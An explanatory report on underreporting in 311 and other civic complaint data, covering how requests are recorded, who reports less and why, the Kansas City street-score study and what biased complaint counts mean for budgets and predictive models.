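# Underreporting in 311 and other civic complaint data, and its effect on predictive models

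## How a complaint becomes a record, and what the record leaves out

A 311 system handles non-emergency questions and requests to a city. Residents of hundreds of towns and cities in the United States and Canada can dial 3-1-1, or use a website, an app or a text message, to ask about recycling rules or report a pothole, a rat or an apartment without heat. The log of these requests, called civic complaint data, is one of the main ways a city learns about the state of its streets and buildings. But people who face the same problem do not complain equally often, so a street with few complaints may have few problems, or it may have many that residents don't report. Underreporting means that a place produces fewer reports than the same problems would produce elsewhere in the city, or fewer than the problems that exist. It matters to anyone who maps complaints, uses them to set budgets or trains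 a predictive model on them.

### Origins and scale

The 311 number began as a way to take pressure off the police. Baltimore's police department began a trial in October 1996 because 60% of calls to the 911 emergency line in 1995 were not emergencies, according to NCJRS (1997), the US Justice Department's criminal-justice library. The Federal Communications Commission reserved 311 for the whole country in February 1997. Requests for city services came later. Baltimore received its first, about poor street lighting, in February 2001 and opened a citywide call centre in March 2002, according to the city's *Request a City Service or Report a Concern*. Chicago had set up its system in 1999, and New York opened one in March 2003 to replace more than 40 separate agency call centres and hotlines.

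A service request is one logged complaint or request for city action, as distinct from a call made only to get information. Philly311 (2026), Philadelphia's contact centre, counts the two separately and listed 32,582 service requests and 28,023 information requests for February 2026. Chicago's system receives 2.2 to 2.3 million requests a year, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026). The City of Dallas' *Audit of Communications & Customer Experience/311 Service Level Agreements* reports 590,663 requests for fiscal 2024.

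New York's 311 figures are easy to misread because few contacts end in a service request. The system received 36,510,581 contacts in 2025, including 17 million calls, 16.4 million website visits and 2.6 million uses of the app, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Visits NYC311 Call Center to Thank Staff, Take Calls* (2026). The City of New York's *Preliminary Mayor's Management Report* shows 3.77 million completed service requests for fiscal 2025, about one for every ten contacts. The two counts can also move in opposite directions. Contacts fell from 38.2 million in fiscal 2024, according to the City of New York's *Mayor's Management Report*, to about 37 million a year later, while completed requests rose by almost 5%.

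Research papers have blurred the difference between contacts with 311 and service requests. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, put New York's volume at more than 8 million requests a year, yet they mapped only 2,150,628 service requests for 2016 and wrote that 20% of calls and website visits lead to one. Boxer, in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Compliant Data*, repeats both figures, citing a 2011 source for the 20%. It is unclear what the 8 million counted, but it was not service requests. New York has received roughly 3 million of those a year recently, with a record 3.23 million in 2023, according to Tussey and Yan (2025) in *Principles for Open Data Curation*.

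### What one record contains

New York publishes every service request since 2010 as one row in a table. The sociologist Kieran Healy downloaded all the rows up to the end of 2025, about 43 million, and printed a few in *Characteristic NYC Neighborhood Complaints* (Healy, 2026). One records a complaint about banging and pounding at a bar or restaurant on Emmons Avenue in Brooklyn, filed 49 seconds before midnight on 31 December 2019. The police department took the complaint and closed it a little after three in the morning.

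That row records the type of problem, a more detailed description, the time of filing, an address, the responsible agency and a closing time. Tussey and Yan counted 41 columns, many of them nearly empty, and 210 types of complaint. The 20 most common types made up 70% of requests in 2022 and 2023, and the police alone handled 43%. According to NYC Open Data's *311 Service Requests Updates* (2025), the city renamed the type column from "Complaint Type" to "Problem" in December 2025, so older studies use the old name and newer downloads use the new one.

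Some of the information missing from the records matters more than the empty columns. The city removes anything that identifies the person who reported, according to NYC Open Data's *311 Service Requests from 2010 to 2019*, so an analyst cannot tell fifty reports by one neighbour from fifty reports by fifty people. Healy warns that some New Yorkers really like to complain. Healy's copy of the data has no column marking duplicates, meaning second or later reports about the same problem. Other cities' software does flag duplicates, with mixed results. Each row also gives the time somebody reported the problem, but not when the problem began.

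### From a hole in the road to a closed request

Before a pothole in Chicago can become a record, someone has to notice it, and far more people will see a hole on a bus route than one on a dead-end street. The person who notices it may be a city employee, so a map of complaints partly shows where city workers go. Chicago's staff file requests about problems they see while working. In Lowell, Massachusetts, the city's *Overview of Departmental Performance* (2026) lists 1,265 pothole requests from staff in 2025 and 1,232 from everyone else.

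The witness then has to think the hole is worth reporting, which depends on their trust in the city as well as on the hole. Next, they need to know how to report it. Chicago accepts requests by phone, website and app, and through the office of the local alderperson, the ward's elected council member. The log does not include complaints made only to a neighbour or in a group chat.

Complaints can also be lost while callers wait for an agent, because a caller who hangs up has made a contact but not a service request. New York's callers waited 25 seconds on average in fiscal 2025 and 42 seconds in the first four months of fiscal 2026. Philadelphia's waited between three and five minutes in February 2026, and in the first week of that month agents answered only 10% of calls within 30 seconds.

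If the call succeeds, an agent logs the pothole under one of Chicago's predefined categories, and for many types the software picks the department automatically. A wrong category can send the request to the wrong crew, and a researcher who later counts potholes will miss it. Categories also change over the years. Healy notes that New York has completely redone some of them, so a sudden fall in one type of complaint may result from a category change.

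Next the software looks for duplicates. Chicago's system combines reports automatically when, for example, their addresses match exactly, and staff can combine others by hand. If two people report the same hole under different house numbers, the system may record two problems. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that departments often close the extra request without labeling it a duplicate or explaining why. Someone reading the log can then mistake the duplicate for a repair or a refusal.

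The department then checks the hole and opens one or more "work orders", the separate steps of a repair. The request closes when the last work order does. A pothole may need only one work order, while a sewer cave-in can need several. The Inspector General describes a case in which the public sees a 20-day target for the first step, but the targets for all the steps add up to 110 days.

Closing dates can be unreliable. In two years of New York data, Tussey and Yan found 12,450 requests recorded as closed before they opened, 95% of them from the Department of Transportation, which repairs potholes. Another 163,720 opened and closed in the same second. A closing date also doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. Denver's auditor, writing in El Comercio de Colorado (2026), pointed out that partner agencies close the cases that 311 passes to them, and that 311 cannot confirm whether they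 responded promptly. Repair counts don't show how many problems exist, either. New York's crews repaired 229,000 potholes in fiscal 2026, 27% more than the year before, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *More Affordable, Safer, Better Run* (2026). But the total includes the mayor's special repair "blitzes", and a rise in repairs could reflect either more crews or more potholes.

The early steps, up to the logging of the first report, determine the reporting probability, which is the chance that an existing problem is reported at all. Suppose a passer-by has a 50% chance of noticing a hole in the street, then a 10% chance of thinking it worth reporting, a 40% chance of knowing where to report it and a 50% chance of finishing the call. Multiplied together, these give a 1% chance that the passer-by reports the hole. If ten such people pass, each acting independently, the chance that at least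 one of them reports it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If fifty pass, it is about 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a difference in the number of passers-by can create a fourfold gap in reporting probability between two streets whose residents are equally willing to complain.

### Two neighbourhoods

Now put those two probabilities into two neighbourhoods with the same population. Neighbourhood A has 200 potholes and a reporting probability of 10%. Neighbourhood B has 60 potholes and a reporting probability of 40%. After the city has merged duplicates, the expected result is this:

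| Neighbourhood | Potholes that exist | Reporting probability | Potholes with a report | Potholes without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
| B | 60 | 40% | 24 | 36 |

B ranks first by number of reports, although A has more than three times as many potholes. If crews fill every reported hole, the records will show all requests completed in both neighbourhoods, but A will still have 180 potholes.

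The first column of figures shows what this field calls true conditions, or "ground truth", meaning the problems that exist whether or not anyone reports them. An analyst normally sees only the reports. Twenty reports could come from 200 potholes with 10% reported, 50 with 40% or 25 with 80%, and the log would look the same in each case. Dividing by population does not distinguish these cases, since A and B have the same number of residents, and neither does waiting for more data. Suppose potholes open at random, at an average of λ a month, and each has the same independent chance p of being reported. The monthly reports then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, with an average of λ × p. A century of monthly counts would give a very precise estimate of this product, but under these assumptions it could not determine λ or p individually. Statisticians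 therefore call λ and p "not separately identifiable".

Comparing neighbourhoods by income or language has the same limitation. If poorer areas file 30% fewer reports per head, they might have 30% fewer problems, or they could equally have 50% more problems, each less than half as likely to be reported. Boxer makes this objection to earlier studies of New York, which found that complaints vary with geography and demography but could not tell whether the cause was need, reporting or both.

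Checking complaints against the city's own inspections mostly fails to reveal unreported cold apartments in New York because, as Boxer explains, inspectors usually visit a building after a tenant has complained. Kontokosta and colleagues wanted a measure of conditions that did not rely on complaints, but found this "more challenging than it seems". Separating need from reporting requires information or assumptions beyond the complaint counts, such as inspections that no complaint triggered or the timing of duplicate reports.

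The same ambiguity affects comparisons over time. New York's service requests grew by 50% between 2014 and 2023, while by Tussey and Yan's figures the population grew by 0.6%. Conditions in the city are unlikely to have worsened by half. Tussey and Yan attribute at least part of the growth to easier online and mobile access and to wider awareness of the service. 311 also began taking subway complaints in 2021. But the totals alone cannot show how much of the rise came from better reporting and how much from worse conditions.

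Timing gives a second way to describe reporting. The reporting rate is the number of reports an existing problem receives per day, and the reporting delay is the time between a problem arising and its first report. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the average delay is one divided by the rate. The reporting probability depends on both the rate and how long the problem lasts. A problem with rate r that lasts T days has a probability of 1 − e^(−rT) of receiving at least one report. Suppose every pothole in the example disappears after 30 days, whether or not anyone complains. A's 10% then corresponds to a rate of about 0.0035 reports a day. The average delay would be 285 days if holes stayed open until someone reported them, so most holes in A disappear unreported. B's 40% corresponds to 0.017 reports a day and an average delay of 59 days under the same condition.

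### What cities do with the log

A complaint log is the right tool for its first use, answering requests, but problems start when officials treat it as a survey of conditions. Chicago's rat control bureau relies almost exclusively on 311 complaints to decide where to work, according to findings by the city's Inspector General reported in WTTW's *Chicago Can't Keep Trying to Poison Its Way Out of Rat Problem* (2026). Rats can therefore keep breeding undisturbed where nobody reports them.

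Cities also use the data to plan. A department that divided its pothole budget between A and B in proportion to reports would send 55% of the money to B, which has only 23% of the potholes.

The third use is to train predictive models. Kontokosta and colleagues mention models that combine complaints with other city records to predict rodent infestations and illegally converted buildings. Such a model learns from past cases, each labelled with the outcome it is meant to predict. Ideally, the label would record whether a problem exists, but cities usually have only a record of whether someone complained, and use that instead. In neighbourhood A, nobody reported 180 of the 200 potholes, so those 180 enter the training data as sound road.

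## Who reports less, who reports more, and why

Few residents report problems. According to the research slides *The Urban Commons* (2019), about 50,000 people a year, or 8% of Boston's population, use the city's 311 system, and only half of them report a problem in a public place, such as a pothole or a broken street light. So whether a pothole gets reported depends on whether one of these few people comes across it.

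People mostly report problems right outside their homes. Boston's users can register with an address, which lets researchers compare where people live with what they report. In the slides, the median distance from home was 7.3 metres, and 82% of users never reported anything more than 150 metres away. *How Citizen Attachment to Neighborhoods Helps to Improve Municipal Services*, by O'Brien, Offenhuber and colleagues, gives the share as four in five reports, but the figure in the slides is a share of users, and the two can differ when a few users file hundreds of reports. On either measure, outsiders can't be relied on to report problems on a street whose residents don't.

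### Need and awareness

Political scientists studied who contacts city hall long before 311 existed. They first explained complaints by need, expecting people with more problems to complain more. In 1977, Jones, Greenberg, Kaufman and Drew added awareness as a second factor. *Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2020) summarises the argument that better-off neighbourhoods need fewer services but know more about how to get them, so neighbourhoods in the middle should complain most.

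In a toy model, a neighbourhood's well-being, w, runs from 0 to 1, its need is 1 − w, and its awareness is w. Complaints are proportional to need times awareness, or w(1 − w), which is 0.09 when w is 0.1, 0.25 when w is 0.5, and 0.09 again when w is 0.9. The poor neighbourhood (w = 0.1) and the rich one (w = 0.9) therefore file the same number of complaints, although the poor one has nine times the need.

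Some later tests found that need outweighed awareness. Vedlitz, Dyer and Durand (1980) found that contacts in Detroit and Houston fell steadily as incomes and rents rose. Sharp (1984) found much the same in Kansas City, and explained it by assuming that the city's centralised complaint system made awareness roughly equal everywhere. But Hirlinger (1992) used individual interviews and found that white households, and young adults who had been politically active, were more likely to report problems.

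Recent studies of potholes, described below, mostly find that complaints don't follow need, though Sharp's theory implies that they should when there is a single well-known number like 311.

There is little direct evidence on who knows about 311. In a San Francisco survey described by Kontokosta and Hong, Wu (2020) found that people comfortable with technology used 311 more, as did frequent users of parks, libraries and public transport. Frequent users of city services may hear about 311 more often, but they also have more chances to come across problems such as a broken swing or a dirty bus stop.

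### Language, time and internet access

People who speak little English may find it hard to describe a problem, or may assume that the service is not for them. Boston's 311 app works in the city's 11 most spoken languages, but *Digital Service Delivery for Stronger Communities* (Alper and Eisenson, 2025) reports that only 2.3% of users who answered a satisfaction survey in the app did so in a language other than English, while 15% of Bostonians have limited English. This gap suggests that these residents underuse the service, but the 2.3% covers only survey respondents, and a resident with limited English might still file a request in English, perhaps with a child's help.

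Reporting also takes time, and the wait for an agent alone can be several minutes. Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995) found that free time, income and experience in organisations predicted political activity in general, though they did not study 311. A few minutes is not long to report one pothole, but the time adds up for a household with a leaking ceiling, mice and no hot water. Such a household may spend its effort on the worst problem and never report the pothole outside.

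Lack of internet access should matter less than it seems to, because people can still phone, though it does remove the quickest way to report. The app can also be difficult to use. Users of Boston's app rated its ease of use at 3.45 out of 5, and those who had trouble most often mentioned setting the location or tracking their case.

### Distrust, and the expectation that nothing will happen

In interviews in the winter of 2023–24, Boston residents likened getting a city service to "climbing Mount Fuji", and one expected that even after a request "the city ain't gonna do nothing about it". Alper and Eisenson report that many residents felt "burned" by earlier requests. When Chicago closes a request as a duplicate without marking it as one, and the resident sees no repair or explanation, they can reasonably conclude that reporting is a waste of time.

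The interviews show that people hold these beliefs, but not how many reports the beliefs prevent. Voter turnout offers an indirect test, because if silence came from a general withdrawal from government, neighbourhoods with low turnout should also make few 311 calls. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of 311 Data*, White and Trump (2016) found that call rates in New York were negatively related to turnout and census returns and positively related to political donations. Their later summary, *What 311 Calls (Cannot) Tell Us about Political Engagement* (2017), describes the link with turnout as almost nil. Turnout is therefore a poor proxy for reporting, at least in New York, although Alper and Eisenson found that 311 requests and turnout were highly correlated in Boston.

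Satisfaction is equally hard to interpret. Clark and Brudney (2019) found signs that people in San Francisco use 311 more when the city responds well, which fits the idea that people report more when they expect results. Wu found that frequent users there were less satisfied. *Do 311 Systems Shape Citizen Satisfaction with Local Government?* (2014) may reconcile the two findings. It reports that frequent users in San Francisco were more satisfied with their government overall, but less satisfied with particular things such as street and sidewalk maintenance. This would make sense if people call when the pavement is bad and they believe someone will fix it.

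### Fear of landlords and of immigration enforcement

A tenant who reports a cold apartment is in effect reporting the landlord, who learns of the complaint when an inspector visits and, in a small building, may easily guess who made it. Landlords have more power to frighten tenants when they can use immigration status against them. East Harlem tenants told Guerrero (2026) that their landlord was using their status to intimidate them (*'He Can Bury You Alive'*). These allegations concern one landlord, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

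Fear can also discourage complaints that don't involve a landlord. Some Boston residents believe that a pothole request might bring Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, to their street. Alper and Eisenson's only source for this is an interview from February 2024, before the current enforcement campaign began.

The best evidence on 311 itself comes from Baltimore, where Xie, McDowall and Houlihan followed neighbourhoods from 2014 to 2019 for *Are High-Immigrant Neighborhoods Disadvantaged in Seeking Local Government Services?* In high-immigrant neighbourhoods with many Latino or Black residents, a greater concentration of immigrants was associated with fewer requests, but they found no such reduction in those with many White or Asian residents. In the Latino neighbourhoods, the association appeared mainly after 2017, when the federal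 government adopted policies hostile to immigrants.

Reports from Latino immigrant neighbourhoods fell when federal policy changed, and this timing is more convincing evidence of a policy effect than a comparison from a single year. Lower need would explain the drop only if conditions in those neighbourhoods had improved at the same time. Language is also a poor explanation, since residents' English probably didn't worsen that year. Some other local change could still have coincided with the policy.

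The available figures for the immigration enforcement campaign that began in 2025 come from police and emergency lines. In the two weeks after raids began in Los Angeles on 6 June 2025, police calls for service fell to about 44,000, down 28% from nearly 61,000 in the same period a year earlier, according to The Denver Gazette (2025). Large street protests took place in the same weeks, which makes the cause less certain. In Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, 911 calls that used the county's interpreting service fell by 781, or 12.4%, between 2024 and 2025, and Spanish speakers accounted for 729 of that drop, according to The Inquirer (2026). Chicago's 911 calls were down 14% in September and October 2025, compared with 6% for the year up to then, according to Firehouse's *9-1-1 Calls in Chicago Drop with Boost in ICE Patrols*, but crime was falling too.

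It is unclear how much of this carries over to 311. People are more likely to skip a pothole report than an emergency call, so a fear that stops 911 calls should easily stop 311 reports too. But people may be less afraid to report a pothole, because that brings a road crew, while a 911 call may bring armed officers to the door. The worry also extends beyond immigrant families. Among adults who knew of enforcement in their communities in 2025, 71% of those in immigrant families and 36% of those in families whose members were all born in the United States worried about an encounter with immigration authorities, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2026).

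### Bad conditions, renting and other ways to get a repair

Kontokosta and Hong suggest that someone used to seeing rodents in their building may be less likely to complain than someone who sees one for the first time. This is plausible but hard to test, because a test would have to compare people who have the same rodent problem now but different past experience of rodents. The explanation fits street problems less well. In Kansas City, residents of neighbourhoods that reported fewer street problems than their roads warranted were also less satisfied with street maintenance, so they had evidently noticed the bad roads.

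Homeowners might report more because a tidy street protects the value of their homes, while renters may soon move. O'Brien, Gordon and Baldwin (2014), in *Caring about the community, counteracting disorder*, asked Boston's 311 users about this motive. It scored 2.52 out of 5, the lowest of four motives, and did not predict who reported public problems. This is evidence against the property-value explanation, but only among people who already used 311, and the analysis did not compare owners with renters.

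For problems inside the home, however, renters probably report more than owners. An owner whose boiler breaks calls a plumber, while a tenant calls the landlord and then the city if the landlord does nothing. According to Kontokosta and colleagues, about 90% of New York's heat and hot water complaints during the heating season come from multi-unit buildings.

A tenant whose building manager fixes the boiler the same day may never need to call 311. In the data, that tenant looks the same as one who is afraid to complain. Kontokosta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily account for how well landlords respond, so some of the New York buildings they classed as under-reporting may have had good landlords. In Boston, O'Brien, Gordon and Baldwin found that residents who saw their neighbourhood as more cohesive made fewer reports in it, perhaps because they sorted out more problems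 among themselves or left the call to someone next door.

Snow complaints in New York show how hard it can be to separate these causes. Vital City's *For Whom the Plows Come* reports that Staten Island logged 3,546 of them, or 715 per 100,000 residents, while Manhattan logged 146, or about 9 per 100,000. The per-capita ratio is 83 to 1. A difference in willingness to complain can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Staten Islanders may have had worse-ploughed streets, a greater need to drive or fewer building staff to shovel snow.

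### What surveys of individuals found

To learn why people report, O'Brien, Gordon and Baldwin emailed a survey to registered users who had made a request in 2012. About a fifth replied, and the researchers matched 660 complete responses to the respondents' reporting records. The strongest motive was to benefit the community, at 4.32 out of 5, followed by enforcing local norms, at 3.41. People who rated the community motive higher were also more likely to have reported a public problem (odds ratio 1.59).

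The survey provides good evidence about enthusiastic users but almost none about anyone else. Of the respondents, 80% were white and 73% had at least a bachelor's degree. About 65% had reported a public problem, compared with 41% of all users that year.

In a later Boston study, O'Brien and colleagues added voting records and questions about activities such as volunteering. They found that people with strong ties to their home area made more reports near home, while civic-minded people were more likely to say they also reported problems near work or on their commute. Because most people report only near home, local attachment probably accounts for more of the data than civic duty.

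Only a survey that includes non-users can show who doesn't report. Clark and Brudney found no systematic bias in 311 use across a range of socio-economic measures in surveys of San Francisco residents from 2011, 2013 and 2015. *Examination of Social Disparities/Inequalities in Utilization and Quality of 311 Services* (Shi, Yuan and Guo, 2025) reports a preliminary survey in a southeastern US city, in which Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to request services (odds ratio 5.6). The survey had so far collected only 66 responses, all online, so the size of that ratio is unreliable.

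The San Francisco result deserves more weight, and it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that poor residents always use 311 less. But groups that use 311 equally often may still report different shares of the problems they encounter. Suppose 20% of poor and 20% of rich residents use 311 once a year, and the poor residents encounter twice as many problems. Each of their problems is then half as likely to be reported. A survey that measures use but not problems would miss this difference.

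### What neighbourhood studies found

Comparisons between neighbourhoods are more common than surveys because the complaint logs are public. Boston residents filed about 42 requests per 100 people in 2023. Alper and Eisenson found that each extra $1,000 of median income in a census tract (a statistical area of a few thousand people) was associated with 0.20 more requests per 100 people, or about 10 more for an extra $50,000. They did not adjust for the number of problems in each tract, so this difference in 311 use can't be read as a difference in how readily residents report problems.

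Cavallo, Lynch and Scull (2014) tried to avoid the problem of differences in need by choosing complaints that should not depend on wealth. They used requests about potholes, pavements, traffic signals and parking meters in New York, San Francisco and Washington, assuming that all residents have roads. According to Kontokosta and Hong's description of the New York results, households were less likely to report if they were poorer, older, female, Black or Hispanic, or had children.

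This design assumes that need is equal, so it does not separate need from reporting. The assumption may not hold, because parking meters cluster on shopping streets and roads wear at different speeds. *Potholes, 311 reports, and a theory of heterogeneous resident demand* (Cook, Zuhlke and Saywitz, 2024) found that in Houston, poorer tracts and those with more Black or Hispanic residents were more likely to have potholes but had significantly fewer reports. If New York's roads follow the same pattern, Cavallo and colleagues understated the reporting gap.

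Minkoff (2015), in *NYC 311*, included both the inclination to contact the city and the condition of the area in one model. He analysed requests about government-provided goods, graffiti and noise separately, which is sensible because their causes probably differ. But his indicators describe an area's people, housing, economic development and political representation. None of them counts broken street lights, and old housing may be associated with both more problems and different residents. White and Trump have a similar difficulty because they used household income and poverty rates as proxies for neighbourhood problems, and income may affect the willingness to call as well as the need to. They warn against treating 311 calls as a measure of political engagement without good controls for neighbourhood conditions.

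*From Political to Material Inequality* (Levine and Gershenson, 2014) studies snowplough requests in Boston, which allow a better comparison because a storm covers the whole city at once. Levine and Gershenson found that neighbourhoods with many first-generation immigrants were less likely to request services relative to need, while neighbourhoods with more African American residents made many more requests. Kontokosta and Hong's review is misleading when it describes the study as showing that certain racial groups report less, because the study found the opposite for Black neighbourhoods.

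Black areas in Boston made more requests, while Black areas in Houston reported fewer potholes. The two studies cover different cities and services, so both results can be true. Given these results, it is unsafe to apply one citywide "minority underreporting" factor to every type of complaint.

### Complaints about housing and about neighbours

Whether poor areas complain more or less can depend on the type of problem. In Kansas City, street complaints rose with income, while complaints about property conditions fell. Kontokosta and Hong think that residents with serious problems reserve their complaints for those. The older finding that greater need leads to more contact with government may therefore still hold for dangerous buildings, even where it fails for potholes. A model trained on total complaints could give a neighbourhood an average score while missing its road problems.

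Other areas produce more complaints than their conditions would suggest. In *Cleaning Up the Neighborhood*, Dahir, Hwang and Yu (2024) studied rubbish-related requests in five large US cities, using computer vision on Google Street View images to assess the streets independently of complaints. An influx of White residents was associated with a greater tendency to request services. Without the images, an analyst could easily have concluded that these streets were getting dirtier.

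Foot traffic could produce the same pattern. *A community case study of pedestrian environment features of neighborhood walkability* found that requests around 12 public housing developments in Boston were more frequent where the streets were more walkable. Gentrification, the arrival of better-off residents in a poorer area, may also play a part. The study did not test either explanation.

Neighbours may disagree about whether noise or street life is a problem at all. A new neighbour may call the city about music on the front steps that long-time residents consider normal on a summer evening. In *New Neighbors and the Over-Policing of Communities of Color*, Stolper argues that wealthier white newcomers bring such conflicts to New York neighbourhoods, and that their complaints can lead to more contact with the police. The analysis, published by the Community Service Society, covers 2,104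 census tracts from 2011 to 2017. It counts complaints that 311 referred to the police about matters such as residential noise, drinking and "disorderly youth". The Society chose the categories to capture complaints about neighbours and left out complaints about businesses.

The argument is plausible, but anonymous records can't confirm it. A rise in noise complaints in a changing area could come from newcomers, from long-time residents annoyed by newcomers, or from more noise. A predictive model that treats every complaint as proof of a problem may direct police to places where tolerance has changed more than behaviour has.

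### Why a neighbourhood pattern does not describe its residents

It is tempting to read the Houston result as showing that Black and Hispanic residents are less willing to complain. Tract data can't show that. The mistake of inferring what individuals do from group averages is called the ecological fallacy, and an invented example shows how far wrong it can go:

| Tract | Immigrants who report | US-born residents who report | All residents who report |
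|---|---|---|---|
| North | 36 of 600 (6%) | 8 of 400 (2%) | 44 of 1,000 (4.4%) |
| South | 40 of 400 (10%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 70 of 1,000 (7.0%) |

Immigrants report more than US-born residents in both tracts, and twice as much overall (7.6% against 3.8%). A tract-level study would suggest the opposite, because North has more immigrants and fewer people who report. Something about North, such as slow repairs, discourages all its residents from reporting, so a translated leaflet would not address the cause.

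A few very active people can also affect a tract's figures. White and Trump suspect that this happens in New York, but they had no data on individuals to check this. One respondent in the Boston survey made 348 reports of public problems in 2012. The average Boston tract produced 1,427 requests in 2023, so someone who made that many reports in one tract could supply about a quarter of an average tract's requests for the year. If that person moved away, the tract would suddenly appear to have fewer problems.

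In New York, Kontokosta and colleagues compared the neighbourhoods around buildings that seemed to generate too few complaints with those around buildings that seemed to generate too many. They wrote that the population of the first group appears to under-use 311, but their data support a conclusion only about the areas, not about which residents under-report. That may be enough to correct a map of complaints, since the correction depends only on how much each area under-reports. Choosing a remedy requires knowing which people don't report problems and why.

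The table sets out the direction that studies have found for each type of complaint.

| Type of complaint | Direction found | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes and road surface | Fewer reports than conditions warrant in poorer areas and areas with more Black or Hispanic residents | Fairly firm. Houston and Kansas City have evidence on road conditions; the New York result assumes equal need |
| Snow clearing | In Boston, fewer requests relative to need in immigrant areas and more in Black areas | Moderate, from one city. New York's borough gap mixes need with reporting |
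| Rubbish | More requests where White residents are moving in | Moderate. Five cities, with street images as a separate source of evidence |
| Housing and property conditions | More complaints from poorer areas in Kansas City; fewer heating complaints than predicted in some minority and limited-English areas of New York | Unsettled. The problems differ, and good landlords can look like silent tenants |
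| Noise, drinking and other complaints about neighbours | More complaints where better-off newcomers arrive | Weak. The public records do not identify who complained |
| All requests combined | Fewer in Baltimore's Latino and Black immigrant areas; no socio-economic gap in San Francisco's surveys | Mixed. The timing in Baltimore is persuasive; equal use in San Francisco may hide unequal need |

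## Measuring underreporting with inspections, surveys and sensors

To tell whether an area has worse conditions or just residents who complain more readily, an analyst needs a record of conditions that does not depend on complaints. Inspectors can score every street in a city, researchers can walk a sample of blocks, and a sensor can log the depth of water at a junction. The analyst then calculates how many complaints those conditions would produce if everyone reported equally readily, and divides the actual number by this expected number.

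In the earlier example, neighbourhood A has 200 potholes and 20 reports, while B has 60 potholes and 24 reports. Together they have 44 reports for 260 potholes, or 16.9%. At that rate, A would have 33.8 reports and B would have 10.2. The ratio of actual to expected reports is therefore 0.59 for A and 2.36 for B. B's ratio is four times A's because a pothole in B has a 40% chance of being reported, compared with 10% in A.

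The ratio measures only relative reporting. If everyone in both neighbourhoods became half as likely to report, both counts would halve and the ratios would stay the same. Researchers often call a place with a ratio above 1 "over-reporting", but B gets that label even though 36 of its 60 potholes go unreported. To estimate the reporting probability itself, someone has to find individual potholes and check whether each one has a report.

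### Kansas City's streets

Kontokosta and Hong calculated this ratio for street complaints in Kansas City, Missouri. City staff had inspected 29,884 street segments by eye and scored each from 0 to 100. A newly paved street scores 100, streets scoring 40 to 65 need resurfacing, and those below 20 need reconstruction. The researchers compared these scores with 47,952 complaints about street conditions from 2014 to 2017. They also had 21,046 responses to a survey in which residents rated city services from 1 to 5. The city drew the survey sample at random within council districts, so it could include people who never call 311.

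They divided the city into squares 500 metres on a side and estimated the complaints each should produce:

expected complaints = u × (100 − S)/100 × L × H

Here S is the square's average street score, L is its miles of street and H is its number of parcels, or separate plots of land. The constant u is the citywide average number of complaints per street mile per parcel, which they put at 0.0036. A square with a score of 50, two miles of street and 200 parcels has an expected count of 0.0036 × 0.5 × 2 × 200, or 0.72. With a score of 75, the expected count would be 0.36. If residents of the two squares filed the same number of complaints, the square with worse streets would have half the ratio.

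The ratio was below 1 in 407 squares and above 1 in 583.

| | Under-reporting squares | Over-reporting squares |
|---|---|---|
| Number of squares | 407 | 583 |
| Median household income | $35,626 | $76,768 |
| White residents | 34% | 80% |
| Black residents | 55% | 11% |
| Hispanic residents | 12% | 6% |
| Households in poverty | 26% | 8% |
| Average street score (0–100) | 48.00 | 68.27 |
| Satisfaction with street maintenance (1–5) | 2.15 | 2.91 |

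The paper gives the street score of the under-reporting squares as 48.00 in its text and 43.00 in one of its tables. The table above uses 48.00 because the paper's text also describes the gap between the groups as 20 points. The city's engineers equate that gap with two years of wear.

### How far to trust the Kansas City ratio

The formula assumes that expected complaints rise linearly with street damage. At the average scores, the under-reporting squares should produce 1.6 times as many complaints per mile and parcel as the others (0.52 against 0.32). But nobody measured how complaints respond to damage. Residents may ignore hairline cracks and call only about deep holes. If complaints rose with the square of the damage, the ratio would be 2.7. If residents got used to bad roads and complaints rose only with the square root of the damage, it would be 1.3. The size of the estimated reporting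 gap therefore depends on which relationship is assumed.

The scale of the formula is also unclear. Kansas City has about 2,200 miles of street and 208,000 parcels, so an average square has roughly 2.2 miles and 210 parcels. The formula gives such a square at most 1.7 complaints, even if its roads are ruined, while the actual average was 48. Kontokosta and Hong presumably rescaled the results or calculated u for a shorter period. Rescaling doesn't change which squares rank lowest, but it moves squares across the threshold of 1, so the 407-to-583 split is less informative than the ranking.

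A bigger problem is that the formula multiplies street miles by parcels, so a square with twice the streets and twice the homes should produce four times the complaints. That would be right if each household reported every hole in the surrounding streets, but *The Urban Commons* found that Boston's users mostly report problems right outside their homes. If Kansas City's residents do the same, complaints should rise with the number of homes alone, and the formula predicts too many from dense areas.

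The 2017 pothole figures suggest that dividing complaints by street miles and parcels has a large effect. Under-reporting squares averaged 2.51 pothole complaints each and over-reporting squares 3.10, a difference of 24%. After the division, the rates were 0.0056 and 0.058, a tenfold difference. Most of the tenfold gap therefore comes from the under-reporting squares having more streets and parcels. Some of those parcels are vacant and have no residents to complain. Under-reporting squares averaged 23 vacant parcels, compared with 5 elsewhere.

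Complaints may also have raised the street scores by prompting repairs. The city's scores date from 2018, after the complaints. If residents complained about a bad road in 2015 and the city resurfaced it in 2017, the road would have a high score and many past complaints, which the formula counts as over-reporting.

These objections probably don't change the direction of the result, since squares with worse roads, less satisfied residents and apparently more homes filed slightly fewer pothole complaints than the rest. The size of the gap is much less certain.

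### Sharing out pothole repairs

Kontokosta and Hong then asked where a city would fill potholes under three rules. The first allocates repairs in proportion to 311 complaints, and the second allocates them by street score. The third multiplies each square's pothole complaints by the ratio of its expected to actual street complaints, so a square that reports half as much as expected has its complaints doubled. Each rule distributes about 1,665 repairs among four groups of neighbourhoods, ordered by income.

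| Neighbourhoods by income | Median income | Repairs by complaints | Repairs by street score | Repairs by adjusted complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | $25,738 | 413 | 543 | 626 |
| Second quarter | $42,977 | 453 | 425 | 395 |
| Third quarter | $59,492 | 397 | 378 | 323 |
| Richest quarter | $97,885 | 401 | 319 | 320 |

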